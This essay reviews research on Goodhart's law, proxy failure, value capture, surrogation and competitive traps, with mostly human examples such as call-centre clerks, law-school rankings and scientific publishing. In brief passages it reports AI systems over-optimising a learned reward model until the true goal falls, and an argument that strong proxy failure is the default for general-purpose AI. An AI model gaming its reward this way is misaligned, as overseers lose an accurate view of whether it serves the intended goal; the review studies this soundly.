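With normal errors they find a very weak effect, because the correlation goes to zero extremely slowly. If the error's standard deviation is a tenth of the goal's, their rough formula implies that any trouble starts at about one candidate in 5 billion trillion. If the goal lies between 0 and 1 and the error follows an exponential distribution, which has a thicker tail than the normal, the expected goal rises for a while and then stays level, after which a higher score gives no further information about the clerk.

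With a power-law error and the same limited goal, the correlation turns negative, so among clerks who clear a high bar, the worst have the highest scores on average. If the bar is 10, a hopeless clerk, with G = 0, needs an error of at least 10 to clear it, while an excellent one, with G = 1, needs at least 9. Under a power law, the average overshoot is proportional to the minimum error required, so the hopeless clerk's error overshoots by more. With a decay power of 5, the hopeless clerk's expected score is about 13.3 and the excellent clerk's is 13.

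The harm that El-Mhamdi and Hoang describe is a loss compared with stopping sooner. As the manager raises the threshold, the expected value of the goal increases, then falls sharply and ends up at the average for the whole workforce, which is what she could expect from choosing people at random.

When a measure's errors are heavy-tailed, selecting too strictly on it can backfire even if it correlates closely with the goal. As a rough guide, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that selecting a smaller fraction than √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counterproductive, where ρ is the correlation between measure and goal across everybody. A manager should therefore select no fewer than about the top half if ρ is 0.9, or the top 14 per cent if it is 0.99. Selecting only the top 1 per cent safely requires a correlation of 0.99995, which hardly any measure of human work could reach. The guide is too pessimistic if the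 goal is also heavy-tailed. In one of their examples with a heavy-tailed goal, selection became counterproductive only at about one candidate in four million.

The infinite form requires the error to depend on the goal, G. In the construction, the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of G, so the measure looks equally reliable everywhere. But the error's tail gets thicker as G gets worse, so the most extreme scores come from the worst cases.

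They also simulated a program that recommends content to a user whose stated preferences drift towards whatever he has already seen. The measure they used to choose among 100,000 versions of the program underestimated this drift. Across all the versions, the measure and the goal had a correlation of 0.8, but the version that scored highest on the measure scored 986 on the goal, compared with 56,539 for the best version. They say that such a simple example isn't compelling evidence about real systems, but it illustrates how a mistake about feedback can stay hidden until someone uses the measure to choose a version.

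### When the error depends on the goal

Independence is a convenient assumption but often a bad one. The clerks who solve the fewest problems may be the very ones who inflate their counts the most. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption and also change the definitions. Correlation among the top scorers is only a first check for them, and they put more weight on what happens to the expected goal as the bar m rises. (They introduce the relationship as G = M + ξ, but their lemmas and proofs use M = G + ξ, as here.) They distinguish four outcomes:

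- *No Goodhart effect*: the measure stays informative and the goal approaches its highest possible value. Above some bar, Corr(G, M | M > m) > 0, and E[G | M > m] → sup G.
- *Benign*: the measure stops being informative among the top scorers, but the goal still approaches its highest value. Corr(G, M | M > m) → 0, and E[G | M > m] → sup G.
- *Weak*: the expected goal stays below some level l that is short of the maximum. Above some bar, E[G | M > m] < l < sup G.
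- *Strong*: the goal approaches its lowest possible value. E[G | M > m] → inf G.

Here sup G and inf G are the upper and lower limits of the goal's value, which may be infinite. The two papers label the same cases differently. The case where the goal and error are both normally distributed was very weak in the 2024 paper but is benign in the 2025 paper, because the expected goal keeps growing even as the correlation fades. The faulty phone lines were a strong case in 2024 but are only a weak one in 2025, because the expected goal falls back to its average rather than its minimum.

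When the goal and the error are normally distributed, Majka and El-Mhamdi show that dependence between them changes how fast the expected goal rises with the bar but not whether it rises, provided that the goal varies more than the error. If a is the variance of the goal, b the variance of the error and c their covariance, the expected goal grows roughly as (a + c)/(a + b + 2c) times the bar. With equal variances and no covariance, this is half the bar. If the error varies more than the goal and is strongly negatively correlated with it, a + c can be negative, and selecting on the score then makes things worse. In that case, the score was negatively correlated with the goal even before selection.

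In the example of the strong form, errors are heavy-tailed and tend to be large when the goal is small. The expected goal then shrinks roughly as (η/m)^(b−1), where m is the bar, η sets the size of a typical error, and b (no longer a variance) is larger for lighter tails. With η = 1 and m = 10, the expected goal is about a hundredth when b is 3 and about a thousandth when b is 4. So the expected goal shrinks faster with lighter tails as the bar rises, the reverse of what the independent case would suggest. Clearing the bar takes a huge error, and when huge errors are harder to produce, only a very low value of the goal can produce one.

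These results depend on the tails, and people who use a measure rarely know what its tails look like. Majka and El-Mhamdi call for studies of how common heavy tails are in practice. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that the strong form is plausibly the default for general-purpose AI systems under strong optimisation. Their reasons are that developers can't specify exactly what they want, training doesn't fully achieve even what they specify, and nobody can locate the turning point in advance. These are good reasons not to optimise a measure hard without some independent check on whether it still serves the goal. They don't establish that the strong form is the default, because being unable to rule out a dangerous kind of error isn't a reason to expect it.

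### Four ways for the link to break

Manheim and Garrabrant sorted the failures that go by the name of Goodhart's law into four variants.

*Regressional* Goodhart occurs when a proxy is a noisy measure of the goal, so selecting for a high score also selects for error. A clerk who wins the prize for the company's best month will probably do less well the next month, because part of his result was luck.

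In *extremal* Goodhart, the relationship between proxy and goal fails outside the range where people observed it. For example, sweetness was a reasonable guide to nourishing food when ripe fruit was the sweetest thing available, but it is a poor guide when sweets are available too.

*Causal* Goodhart happens when someone tries to achieve a goal by changing a proxy that doesn't cause it. Children who grow up with many books at home tend to do well at school, partly because of the kind of parents who buy them. If a government sent books to every family, children would have more books but the same parents, so their school results might improve less than the correlation suggests.

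In *adversarial* Goodhart, other people with aims of their own learn what the measure rewards and exploit it. John and colleagues retell the story of a rat hunt in Hanoi in 1902. French colonial officials, afraid of plague, paid for dead rats. When the corpses became a nuisance, the officials paid one cent a tail instead and let the whole population join in. People soon noticed tailless rats in the city, perhaps because the catchers had let them go to breed. Some residents started rat farms. When the officials ended the scheme, the farmers released their now worthless rats and the rat population surged.

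Distinguishing the variants is useful because they need different remedies. Averaging a clerk's scores over a year will reduce regressional error, but it would not have prevented the rat farms. Real cases don't always fit one variant. The clerk who works faster but less carefully is responding to the reward for his own benefit, as the rat catchers did, but he hasn't deceived anyone, and the first small shift of effort from care to speed may even help the callers.

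### When the measure leaves something out

The call-centre measure omitted care, and care fell to zero. Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell proved in 2020 that this happens under fairly general conditions. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* restates their theorem and examines what it establishes.

The model represents the world as a list of n features, such as one person's health or the amount of beauty in a city, each with a lowest possible value. True utility depends on all n features, while the proxy depends on only some of them. Resources are limited, so only some combinations of features are feasible. Utility, the proxy and resource use all change without jumps, and each rises when any feature it depends on rises. More of any feature is therefore better, but it also uses more resources. The model contains no uncertainty. An optimiser moves through feasible combinations towards one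 that maximises the proxy.

Under these assumptions, if the process settles down, every feature that the proxy omits ends up at its lowest possible value. If an omitted feature were still above its minimum, the optimiser could lower it and spend the freed resources on a feature that the proxy includes. This would raise the proxy, so the proxy wasn't yet at its maximum.

The theorem depends mainly on the assumption that every feature uses up some limited resource, such as time or money. If knowing the bank's computer system makes a clerk both faster and more careful, then up to a point the clerk can take more care without losing speed, and nobody gains by removing that care. The theorem applies where the features compete for the same hour or the same budget. It also describes only where the process ends, not how long it takes to get there.

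Driving the omitted features to their minimum can be disastrous, but it isn't always. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that it can be by adding a condition called *compactness*, which requires that, for any level of utility, the feasible states at least that good form a closed and bounded set. If the condition holds, then for any proxy and any level of utility, however low, there is some omitted feature such that, if its minimum is low enough, optimising the proxy eventually pushes true utility down to that level or below.

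Neth thinks this condition is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because the harm depends on how far the omitted feature can fall. In his example, people care equally about happiness, x, and beauty, y. True utility is x + y, neither can go below zero, and the limit on resources is 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. The best feasible state has about 3.32 of each, for a total of about 6.64. If the optimiser maximises happiness alone, beauty falls to zero and the total is about 4.25. That is worse for people who started with 3 of each, a total of 6, but slightly better for people who started with 2 of each, a total of 4. Their losses are limited because beauty can't go below zero.

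The condition is too strong because it excludes any utility function with a lower bound, and a proxy can surely fail even if there is a limit to how bad life can get. Neth offers two replacements. Under *minimal balance*, the best feasible states always include more than the minimum of at least one omitted feature, so maximising the proxy can't lead to the best outcome. Under *actual balance*, the present state includes more than the minimum of some omitted feature, and every feasible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the present one, so maximising the proxy is worse than doing nothing.

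In the call centre, actual balance holds whenever a clerk starts with some speed and some care, because he is solving problems and would solve none without care. Neth's own example is a university department that maximises its number of publications. The department could perhaps accept slightly less significant papers in return for many more of them, but no quantity of papers would make up for significance falling to the minimum.

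Neth also separates two kinds of loss, which helps in deciding whether to use a poor proxy. The first is the gap between the best outcome that the available resources allow and the outcome the proxy produces, which is about 2.4 in the example of happiness and beauty. The second is the gap between the starting point and the proxy's outcome. This loss is 1.75 for the people who began with 3 of each and −0.25, a gain, for those who began with 2. If working out and pursuing what people really value would itself cause a loss of more than 2.4, the crude proxy is the better choice. Whether the proxy is also better than doing nothing depends on how good the starting point is.

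These results are about idealised optimisers, but experiments have found a similar rise and fall. Neth cites work by Gao and colleagues, who saw it when they trained AI systems on a simplified model of the reward.

### A general account of proxy failure

John and colleagues try to describe what all these cases have in common. In their terms, a *regulator* has a goal and uses a proxy to reward or select *agents*. The regulator can be a government, a market, a peahen choosing a mate or a system in the brain, and the agents can be people, peacocks or patterns of neural activity. Regulators can't observe the goal directly or foresee every consequence of what the agents do. They also have to rank options, which is hard to do consistently without reducing everything to one scale.

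Pressure towards failure arises when the proxy has consequences for the agents and the system is complex enough to offer several routes to the proxy, some of which bypass the goal. The pressure grows with the stakes. In the call centre, learning the computer system raises both the call count and the number of solved problems, tracing a payment mostly raises the number of solved problems, and hanging up raises only the call count. The manager introduces her target to encourage clerks to learn the system. They will also discover hanging up, which takes less effort, and may give up tracing payments so that they have time for more calls. John and colleagues expect the proxy and the goal to diverge more often as systems become more complex, but acknowledge that nobody has tested this rigorously.

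Optimising a proxy doesn't always stop it from serving the goal. Some proxies are so closely tied to the goal that agents can't fake them. A weightlifter, for example, can't fake the strength needed to lift a heavier bar. Other proxies become inflated but remain useful. If every school marks more generously, an A means less, but a pupil with an A may still know more than a pupil with a B. A regulator may also be able to tolerate some error, or the scheme may collapse and end the damage, as in Hanoi.

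Competition can also constrain the regulator itself. A bank whose call centre solves nothing will lose customers if they can easily move their accounts, so it has a reason to notice the problem. John and colleagues expect failures to be worst and most persistent where regulators face few such constraints, as they think is the case in some human institutions.

The bare claim that there is always a pressure is hard to disprove, because if a proxy keeps working for decades, one can say that something held the pressure back. It is easier to test whether proxies fail more often when the stakes are high and there are many easy shortcuts. If proxies with both conditions held up as well as those with neither, that would be evidence against the account.

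The journal published the article with some twenty commentaries, and several disputed what should count as failure. Pernu (2024), in *Proxy failure as a feature of adaptive control systems*, argues that whether a proxy fails depends on the point of view. John and colleagues describe addiction as proxy failure because drugs act directly on the dopamine signals that the brain uses to estimate value. Pernu replies that everything is working from the dopamine system's point of view, and that we see a failure only because we take the side of the whole person and her long-term aims. He is right that calling something a failure means taking a side, as it did when the bank's owners and its callers disagreed about calls per hour. This is not a serious problem when the goals are a person's own, since her dopamine system has no interests to weigh against hers.

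Kapeller, Puehringer and colleagues accept the idea but warn that it shouldn't obscure the other ways proxies do damage. A measure that overlaps only partly with the goal can mislead people from the start, before anyone has reacted to it. An employer who scored applicants by handwriting would hire badly even if no applicant knew. Watve (2024), in *Proxy failure in academia*, considers the account too mild for his own field. He says researchers, journals and universities have reached a more advanced stage, in which different players reinforce one another's proxy failures and outsiders make a living from them.

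Another commentary compared proxies with heuristics, the rules of thumb that people use to make decisions. Heuristics also substitute something simple for something complicated, but successful ones don't break down through feedback. The commentary suggested that this is because the regulator and the agent have aligned goals. For example, choosing restaurants by the length of the queue can work for years, but it stops working if a restaurant owner finds out and hires people to stand in line.

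## How does a measure become a person's own aim?

A restaurant owner who hires people to stand in line is gaming a measure. He lengthens the queue for what it brings him, without changing his own opinion of the food, and he would stop if diners no longer judged restaurants by their queues. Similarly, the clerk in the multitask model neglects care only because the bank pays for speed. But some people come to want the number for itself and keep pursuing it when nobody rewards them.

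It is hard to tell by watching whether people have adopted a measure as their own aim or are only working to it. *Signaling and meaning in organizational analytics* describes an analytics centre with a dashboard that recorded how quickly staff dealt with requests for data. When requests stalled because the requester hadn't replied to questions, one team member said "we should just delete it because it's pulling our numbers down". The remark sounds as if the speaker had forgotten what the requests were for, but the staff were also frustrated that they couldn't explain delays to the rest of the organisation, which suggests that they still judged their work by something other than speed.

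### Capture and controlled use

Nguyen sets three conditions for value capture:

1. A person or group has values that are rich, subtle or not yet fully formed.
2. They are immersed in a setting, often an institution, that presents an explicit version of some value, usually simplified, standardised or quantified.
3. That version, unmodified, comes to dominate their reasoning in the relevant part of life.

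Nguyen's opening example is a couple, John and Shelley, on a long European holiday. They wouldn't go to the opera because it involved too few steps, and they cancelled dinners when their fitness trackers showed that they were short of the day's goal. They had a running score for steps but not for friendship, and Nguyen guesses that they never decided steps mattered more than art or friendship.

Nguyen deliberately uses the strong word "dominate", which excludes the walker who reviews her step count every few months and the law-school applicant who gives up some prestige for the training she wants. He calls these cases *controlled use* because both people treat the number as a tool and can drop it. Taking a value from outside and then adapting it isn't capture either. For example, a friend taught Nguyen to hear what was thrilling in live jazz, and over the years he worked out for himself what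 he loved in it.

Controlled use is easy to confuse with what he calls *application capture*. Suppose an academic has said throughout her career that she cares about truth and understanding, but she judges her articles by their citations and the rank of the journal, and then writes more like the ones that did well. Her stated values haven't changed, so surveying her values wouldn't reveal the capture. In *wholesale* capture, the stated values change too, as when someone who entered a profession for joy now says she is in it for the money.

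A walker who controls how she uses her step count usually behaves the same as one who has been captured by it. But the walker in control can discover that the count is a poor guide, because she has other ways to tell whether she is healthier, such as whether her knees hurt. If she starts judging her health by the count itself, any check she makes will confirm that the count is a good guide. Nguyen has heard many people say that they bought a tracker for health or happiness and realised years later that they had forgotten that goal.

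Nguyen describes value capture as outsourcing the work of deciding what one values. That work is slow and often painful, while someone who adopts a ready-made measure immediately gets an answer and a way of justifying herself that strangers understand. But she stops adjusting the value to her own circumstances. Nguyen's account of this adjustment comes from the philosopher Elijah Millgram, who argues that people learn what to value by trying out a goal and noticing whether life with it is absorbing or dull. When Nguyen took up rock climbing, he aimed at climbs with a higher difficulty grade, as most beginners do, and was miserable. He began to look for elegant climbs instead, and came home from trips restored.

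He could do this because nobody needed his idea of a good climb to match anyone else's, but large institutions need consistent measures. In an example Nguyen borrows from the historian Theodore Porter, the English once measured land in hides, each the amount needed to support an average family. A hide was smaller in a fertile valley than in poor country, so only local people could say how big one was. An acre is the same size everywhere, which suits a distant official, but a family can't tell from the acreage whether the land will support them. Someone who adopts an institution's measure as a personal value is adopting a measure designed, like the acre, for use at a distance.

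Nguyen thinks that groups are vulnerable too. The United Nations publishes the Human Development Index, which ranks countries by quality of life, and the committee behind it clearly said that the ranking was a gross oversimplification. According to the anthropologist Sally Engle Merry, whose research Nguyen retells, governments largely ignored this warning and became intensely interested in their rank, although no concrete reward depended on it. This is good evidence that people will pursue a number without a concrete reward, but weaker evidence of harm. The index combines life expectancy, schooling and income, so a government that had attended only to income might well serve its people better by chasing the index.

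### Law schools before and after the rankings

Nguyen's main evidence is Espeland and Sauder's research on law schools, published as *Engines of Anxiety* (2016). They say that before law schools were ranked, applicants read about a school's mission, talked to people and visited, which often pushed them to ask what they wanted from a legal career.

The ranking formula gives most weight to the grades and admission-test scores of incoming students and the employment rate of graduates. Espeland and Sauder report that most schools have abandoned their original missions and rebuilt their admissions and teaching around the formula.

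Nguyen accepts that the schools may only have been responding to incentives, and a later episode supports that possibility. In November 2022 Yale Law School, long ranked first by *US News*, stopped supplying the magazine with data. Its dean, Heather Gerken, complained that the formula discouraged schools from supporting public-interest careers. Harvard and many others also withdrew, and the magazine continued to rank them using public data. These deans had evidently kept their own idea of a legal education through three decades of rankings, though a school at the top also risked least by acting on it.

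The applicants, most of whom seemed to care about rank for its own sake, are a harder case. Nguyen calls them a clear example of value capture, and they may be. But Espeland and Sauder studied online discussions between prospective students, and people who take part in these are probably more preoccupied with rank than other applicants. Many employers also hire by rank, so a higher-ranked school gives an applicant more job options, whether or not she has thought about which job she wants. Applicants who chose the higher-ranked school even when it was worse for their intended career would be better evidence of value capture.

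### An older account of the same slide

The sociologist Robert Merton described a similar change in officials in *Bureaucratic Structure and Personality* (1940). He called it the *displacement of goals*, in which "an instrumental value becomes a terminal value". A large office needs its staff to follow rules reliably, so to be safe it trains them to feel more strongly about the rules than the work requires. Staff also build their careers on caution and seniority. In time, they care about following the rules and forget what the rules were for.

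Merton's example was Bernt Balchen, a Norwegian pilot on Admiral Byrd's expedition to the Antarctic. Balchen had applied for American citizenship, which required five years' continuous residence in the United States. Officials ruled that he had broken his residence by going to Antarctica, although he had travelled on an American-flagged ship as a valued member of an American expedition.

Merton's essay was theoretical, and the Balchen ruling doesn't show whether the officials believed in the rule or feared the consequences of bending it. If they were afraid, they were like the clerk who winces as he hangs up. Merton argued that such fear might turn into conviction because an organisation rewards people whose conviction is sincere.

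### Experiments on surrogation

Accounting researchers have tried to produce something like Merton's displacement in experiments. They call it *surrogation*, which means treating a measure of a strategy as if it were the strategy. Suppose a firm wants satisfied customers and measures their satisfaction with a survey. A manager who surrogates will treat a higher survey score as greater satisfaction, even when he has reason to think the survey has missed something.

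*Lost in Translation* (Choi, Hecht and Tayler, 2012) reported two experiments on how pay affects surrogation. As predicted, people surrogated most when their pay depended on a single measure of a strategy, and less when it depended on several. The prediction drew on the psychological theory of *attribute substitution*, which holds that people faced with a hard question often answer an easier one without noticing. For example, a manager asked whether customers are satisfied might answer with the satisfaction score. A management article in the NZ Herald suggests that using several measures helps because it makes it obvious that no single one captures the whole strategy, though it also makes performance more complicated to judge.

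In *Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems* (2013), Choi and colleagues then tested whether giving managers a say in strategy reduces surrogation. People who chose the strategy surrogated less. Deliberating about the strategy without choosing it made no detectable difference, which surprised the researchers. A firm that consults its managers at length but decides without them may therefore do little to reduce surrogation.

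*The Effects of Incentive Systems and Organizational Culture on Strategy Surrogation* (Akinyele, 2019) reports a related experiment with 80 online workers in place of managers. They read a short case about a firm whose culture favoured either control or flexibility, then made decisions for either fixed or performance-linked pay. Performance-linked pay increased surrogation, and culture had no significant effect. With only 80 people across four conditions, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect of culture.

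A more serious difficulty with these results is that someone who favours a measure because it earns them money may still know that it isn't the strategy. Akinyele says that university teachers who raise students' grades to get better evaluations have surrogated the evaluations for good teaching. But a teacher who does this probably knows that a good evaluation isn't the same as good teaching, and is gaming the measure as the restaurant owner did.

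The best evidence that surrogation is not gaming comes from managers whose pay doesn't depend on the measure. A working paper, *Surrogation*, reports that they still surrogate, treating the measure as if it were the strategy, when the measure is merely present and they have nothing to gain. The paper also offers support for the theory that surrogating takes less mental effort than keeping measure and strategy apart. Manheim adds that surrogation is especially likely when an organisation never made its goals clear, which leaves people with little except the measure to guide them.

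Letting managers adjust the measures may also help. *Reducing Strategy Surrogation* (2023) tested flexible measurement systems in decisions about new products. Flexibility reduced surrogation when business conditions were changing quickly and investing in one project meant giving up another. All these experiments concern how people judge a strategy that a firm has given them, so they don't show whether measures reshape what people want from their own lives.

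### Points and pedometers

In *Medium Maximization* (2003), Christopher Hsee and colleagues addressed that question more directly by offering people a choice between a short task for 60 points and a slightly longer one for 100. People could only exchange the points for ice cream, getting vanilla for 60 or pistachio for 100. Most chose the longer task, but most also said they preferred vanilla. When the researchers offered the same tasks and ice creams without points, far fewer people chose the longer task. The points led some people to work longer for a reward they liked less.

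In *Overearning* (2013), Hsee and colleagues let people relax to pleasant music or interrupt it with a harsh noise to earn chocolates. Participants could eat the chocolates there but couldn't take any away. Those with a high earning rate earned more than twice as many as they ate.

Nobody in these experiments came to believe that points or uneaten chocolates made life worthwhile. More points usually buy something better, so pursuing them is a reasonable habit that failed in a setting where they did not. Still, the ice-cream result counts against the view that people adopt a measure only when they are unsure what they want, because these participants knew which flavour they liked.

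*The Hidden Cost of Personal Quantification* (2016), by the marketing researcher Jordan Etkin, reports six experiments on activities that people do for pleasure. In one, about a hundred students coloured in shapes, and those who could see how many they had finished coloured more and enjoyed it less. In another, students who could see a pedometer's count walked more and enjoyed the walking less. She found a similar pattern with reading. Etkin argues that counting draws attention to output, which makes leisure feel like work. She also found that measurement could make people less likely to continue the activity.

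If someone walks for pleasure, a rising step count and falling enjoyment are a small case of proxy failure, in which the same person sets the goal and works to the measure. But Etkin's experiments lasted a day at most, so they can't show whether someone who has worn a tracker for three years still minds it, has stopped noticing it or now enjoys walking only when the steps are counted.

### Scores that people can put down

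In Daily Nous' *Value Capture in Philosophy*, Nguyen recalls entering philosophy because he loved strange questions about the meaning of life. In graduate school he learned that philosophers rank journals and departments by status, and he became obsessed with moving up the rankings. The high-status journals mostly published technical work on narrow problems, so he wrote that kind of work, though it bored him.

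Nguyen's book *The Score* (2026) compares this with people's love of scores in games, which had puzzled him. As 99% Invisible's *The Score* summarises the argument, a game also gives players a crude definition of success that they didn't write. They accept it for an evening and can abandon it whenever they like. Many play for the struggle itself, which Nguyen calls *striving play*. They need to want to win while the game lasts, but afterwards they care more about whether it was interesting. Fly fishing, for example, lets Nguyen concentrate for hours on a river that would otherwise bore him within a minute.

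The book improves on the earlier paper here. A keen chess player comes close to meeting Nguyen's third condition when she lets an unmodified outside standard dominate her thinking for three hours, but it does her no harm. Harm seems to occur only if the standard still dominates her thinking after the game should have ended, or if she never had the choice of leaving. An office leaderboard that ranks staff by how much AI they use may look like a game, but the staff can't stop playing when it gets dull.

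Nguyen also applied the argument to his own grading. Students in his class on the ethics of technology and design now create the assignments and the grading system democratically. He thinks their system was quite good, but he was more pleased that they had argued seriously about what an education is for. Choi and colleagues would probably stress that the students also got to decide.

Even when people choose their own targets, aims that are hard to measure can drop out. In a slightly fictionalised example from Nguyen's own university, humanities staff agreed to push the administration for 5 per cent more posts and a 20 per cent increase in the representation of people of colour. Nguyen would also have liked to push for creative work and a wider range of intellectual interests. These were left out because a large group had to be able to measure its progress, and nobody could think how to track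 them over the years. He calls this *value swamping*.

### Does capture reduce agency?

Nguyen is less sure than many of his readers that capture violates autonomy. In the abstract of a preprint, he describes captured people as outsourcing "a central component of our autonomy". In a note to the published paper, he says that an earlier version argued that capture violates autonomy, and that he gave up this argument because of his reading of philosophers, especially feminist ones, who criticise idealised pictures of autonomy. He is now undecided. His published argument is that people who keep adjusting their values end up with values that suit them better.

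Many people choose their trackers knowing roughly how the device will change them and wanting that change. Nguyen replies that a value can still fit a person badly even if she consented to it. He compares such a value to a software licence, which a user can accept or refuse but can't edit. The comparison works better for a profession than for a watch. A wearer can't change how the watch counts steps, but she can usually set a lower goal, ignore it on holiday or stop wearing it. A young academic can't set aside her citation count in the same way. Consent should count for more when a person can easily stop using the measure.

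A clear target can also help people do what they already wanted to do. In *Effectiveness of wearable activity trackers to increase physical activity and improve health*, Ty Ferguson and colleagues (2022) combined the results of 39 systematic reviews and found that trackers led people to walk about 1,800 more steps a day, although the effects on quality of life were typically small. Someone who had meant to walk more for years and now does so has gained some agency, because she is better able to act on her own aims.

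Nguyen accepts much of this. He says that capture is a trade-off and not always wrong, and that people can get the benefits of a target through controlled use. But this reply is a little too easy, because he can count every helpful tracker as controlled use and reserve the word "capture" for the rest. He also underestimates how much commitments depend on not being constantly questioned. A walker who asks every wet morning whether steps really serve her health will stay in bed. She needs to stop asking for a while, so her agency depends on whether she eventually asks and has something besides the step count to judge by.

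The objection that all values come partly from outside is harder to answer. Nguyen replies that in the unproblematic cases people start from an outside value and adapt it, as he did with jazz. But a monk who adopts the Rule of Saint Benedict takes on an explicit standard from a large institution and tries to live by it as written. Nguyen's short definition of capture is adopting an outside value without adapting it, so by that definition the monk is captured. Some people would accept that conclusion, but others would say the monk benefits from a rule he can't change to suit his mood, much as a violin student benefits from a teacher who won't let her skip scales.

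Nguyen's appeal to boredom and misery has a related gap. He notes that captured people can be wholehearted, like a businessman who energetically devotes himself to making money. If interest and engagement are signs that a value fits, this man's values fit him very well. Nguyen can reply that the businessman would have found something better had he looked. He may be right, but the man's feelings give him no reason to look.

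So capture reduces agency when people can no longer notice that a measure has stopped serving them, or can't act on it when they do. Adopting a value from outside, even whole, isn't enough. By that standard, Nguyen had not lost his agency entirely when he was chasing journal rankings. After about ten years in the profession, he noticed that he was bored, threw out the metrics and went back to the questions he loved, at what looked like serious risk to his career.

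## Why do people keep serving a proxy they know to be poor?

Nguyen could reject his profession's metrics because he was willing to risk his career. Most people who know a measure is poor won't take that risk, and taking it often achieves little. A clerk who ignores the call count while his colleagues chase it only lowers his own ranking. Competition can therefore keep a whole profession or industry serving a proxy that nobody in it would defend.

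### Two banks and a training budget

Suppose two banks in the same town must each decide whether to train their clerks properly. Training costs a bank £3 million a year. Clerks often move from one bank to the other, so each training scheme adds £2 million a year to each bank's income. If neither bank trains its clerks, each makes a profit of £5 million a year. The accounts record what training costs but not how skilled the clerks are.

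| Profit in £ million (first bank, second bank) | Second bank trains | Second bank doesn't train |
|---|---|---|
| First bank trains | 6, 6 | 4, 7 |
| First bank doesn't train | 7, 4 | 5, 5 |

If the second bank trains its clerks, the first makes 7 by not training and 6 by training. If the second bank doesn't, the first makes 5 by not training and 4 by training. Either way, the first bank makes more if it stops training, and the same is true of the second. Both end up with 5 when they could have had 6. Their callers also lose, since they now reach clerks who can't trace a missing payment, but the table doesn't include that loss.

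Game theorists call this a *prisoner's dilemma*. Both managers may understand it, but that doesn't change the payoffs. If one manager trains on principle while her rival doesn't, her bank loses £1 million, the rival gains £2 million, and her owners may well replace her.

The banks are trapped because training costs a bank £3 million, which is more than the £2 million it gets back from its own scheme but less than the £4 million the two banks get from it together. If clerks never moved and the bank that trained them received the whole £4 million, both banks would train. The waste grows with the number of competitors. With ten banks, and each scheme still worth £2 million to every bank, each would make £22 million if all of them trained and £5 million if none did, yet any one of them could still gain £1 million by stopping.

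Two banks that deal with each other year after year might keep training, each on condition that the other does, but ten would find it harder. The usual remedy is a rule for everyone, as with the ten-hour day. In 1964 the British Parliament allowed training boards to collect a levy from all the firms in an industry and pay grants to those that trained.

### Braganza's model of competition by proxy

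The same result can follow without anyone doing these sums. If banks that train earn less, they may shrink or sell out to banks that don't, and their habits disappear with them. Paul Smaldino and Richard McElreath simulated a similar process in science. Laboratories that published more were more likely to pass on their methods, and rigour declined even though no simulated scientist changed methods to get ahead.

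In *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* (2022), the neuroscientist Oliver Braganza thought this left out the important fact that many scientists care whether their results are true. He combined selection of this kind with the economists' multitask model, in which people divide their effort between tasks.

His standard simulation has 100 agents, whom we can imagine as scientists. Their shared goal is good research and their proxy is publications. Each agent puts in some effort, e, and has a way of working, which Braganza represents as an angle, θ. An agent at 0° works purely for the proxy. An agent at γ, the angle between the proxy and the goal, works purely for the goal. The results of the work are:

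- proxy = e × cos θ
- goal = e × cos(γ − θ)

If γ is 45°, ten units of effort produce the following:

| Way of working (θ) | Proxy | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 10 | 7.1 |
| 22.5° | 9.2 | 9.2 |
| 45° | 7.1 | 10 |

With this proxy, even a scientist who cares only about publishing does some good. If γ were 90°, she would do none, and if it were larger, she would do harm.

In each round, the agents first adjust their effort. An agent gets some satisfaction from contributing to the goal, multiplied by how much she cares about it, g. She also gains from beating a survival threshold or loses from falling short, and a shortfall hurts her more than twice as much as an equal surplus pleases her. She weighs all this against the burden of effort, which is lower for talented agents. The threshold depends on how the other agents score on the proxy. If competition, c, is 0.9, only the top tenth clear it.

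In the selection step that follows, some agents below the threshold leave the profession and newcomers replace them. Each newcomer copies the working methods of a randomly chosen successful agent, with a small random change, but doesn't inherit that agent's talent. The goal doesn't directly affect who stays.

Braganza first ran the model for 100 rounds with agents who cared nothing for the goal. More competition made them work harder, which benefited the goal up to a c of about 0.6. Beyond that, a growing number gave up because the threshold was out of reach. Those whose work mainly served the goal tended to give up first, even if they were talented, and some of the losers were contributing more to the goal than many of the winners. Ways of working also drifted towards the proxy, and more intense competition sped this up. When γ was 90°, the proxy still peaked at a c of about 0.6, but the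 goal did best with much less competition, so anyone judging the system by its proxy would make it far too competitive.

When agents cared moderately about the goal, their drift over 10,000 rounds stopped short of pure proxy work. Agents who had drifted furthest got so little satisfaction from their work that they didn't put in enough effort to survive. The stopping point depended on the quality of the proxy and on how much agents cared about the goal. The intensity of competition affected how quickly they reached that point but not where it was, and more intense competition made them less happy. Braganza calls the result *lock-in*, because the agents value the goal, know they are doing little for it, and carry on. When he let them choose their way of working instead of inheriting it, they ended up about twice as far from pure proxy work.

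These patterns held through many changes to the settings, but nobody has measured γ for a real profession, so we can't use the figures to decide how competitive science should be. The agents also can't change the proxy, whereas real scientists can argue for a different one, so the model can't explain why they so rarely get it.

Outside the model, Braganza suggests that the winners of a competition usually decide what counts as winning. Successful scientists, for example, choose which papers to publish and whom to hire, and they owe their positions to the existing measure. He also points out that a scientist who gives up a questionable method may lose the grant that pays her assistants. The harm to them would be certain and immediate, while the harm her method does to science is uncertain and spread over many people. Loyalty to her assistants, which is harder to argue against than greed, may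 then lead her to keep serving the proxy.

### Meditations on Moloch

The best-known informal account of such traps is *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), by the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander. He uses Moloch, a demon in Allen Ginsberg's poem "Howl", to explain what keeps a system going when everyone hates it. His fourteen examples include arms races, sweatshops and scientific publishing.

In one example, a few rats reach an island with plenty of food and spend their spare time making art. Their numbers grow until food runs short. Now rats that give up art to search for food leave more offspring, and after some generations no rat makes art. They are no better fed than before, because all their competitors have made the same sacrifice.

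The story assumes competition so intense that anyone who holds on to the value others sacrifice disappears. Alexander knows that competition is usually weaker than this, and he names four things that restrain it: spare resources, physical limits, the need to please customers or voters, and people's ability to make and enforce agreements. His pessimism is mainly about the future, because he expects new technology to weaken these restraints. Later writers have taken up one such case, the competitive pressure to adopt AI. But Alexander has no way of measuring how strong competition is in any of his examples, and this matters a great deal because a bank with loyal customers and healthy profits can afford a training scheme that a bank close to failure can't.

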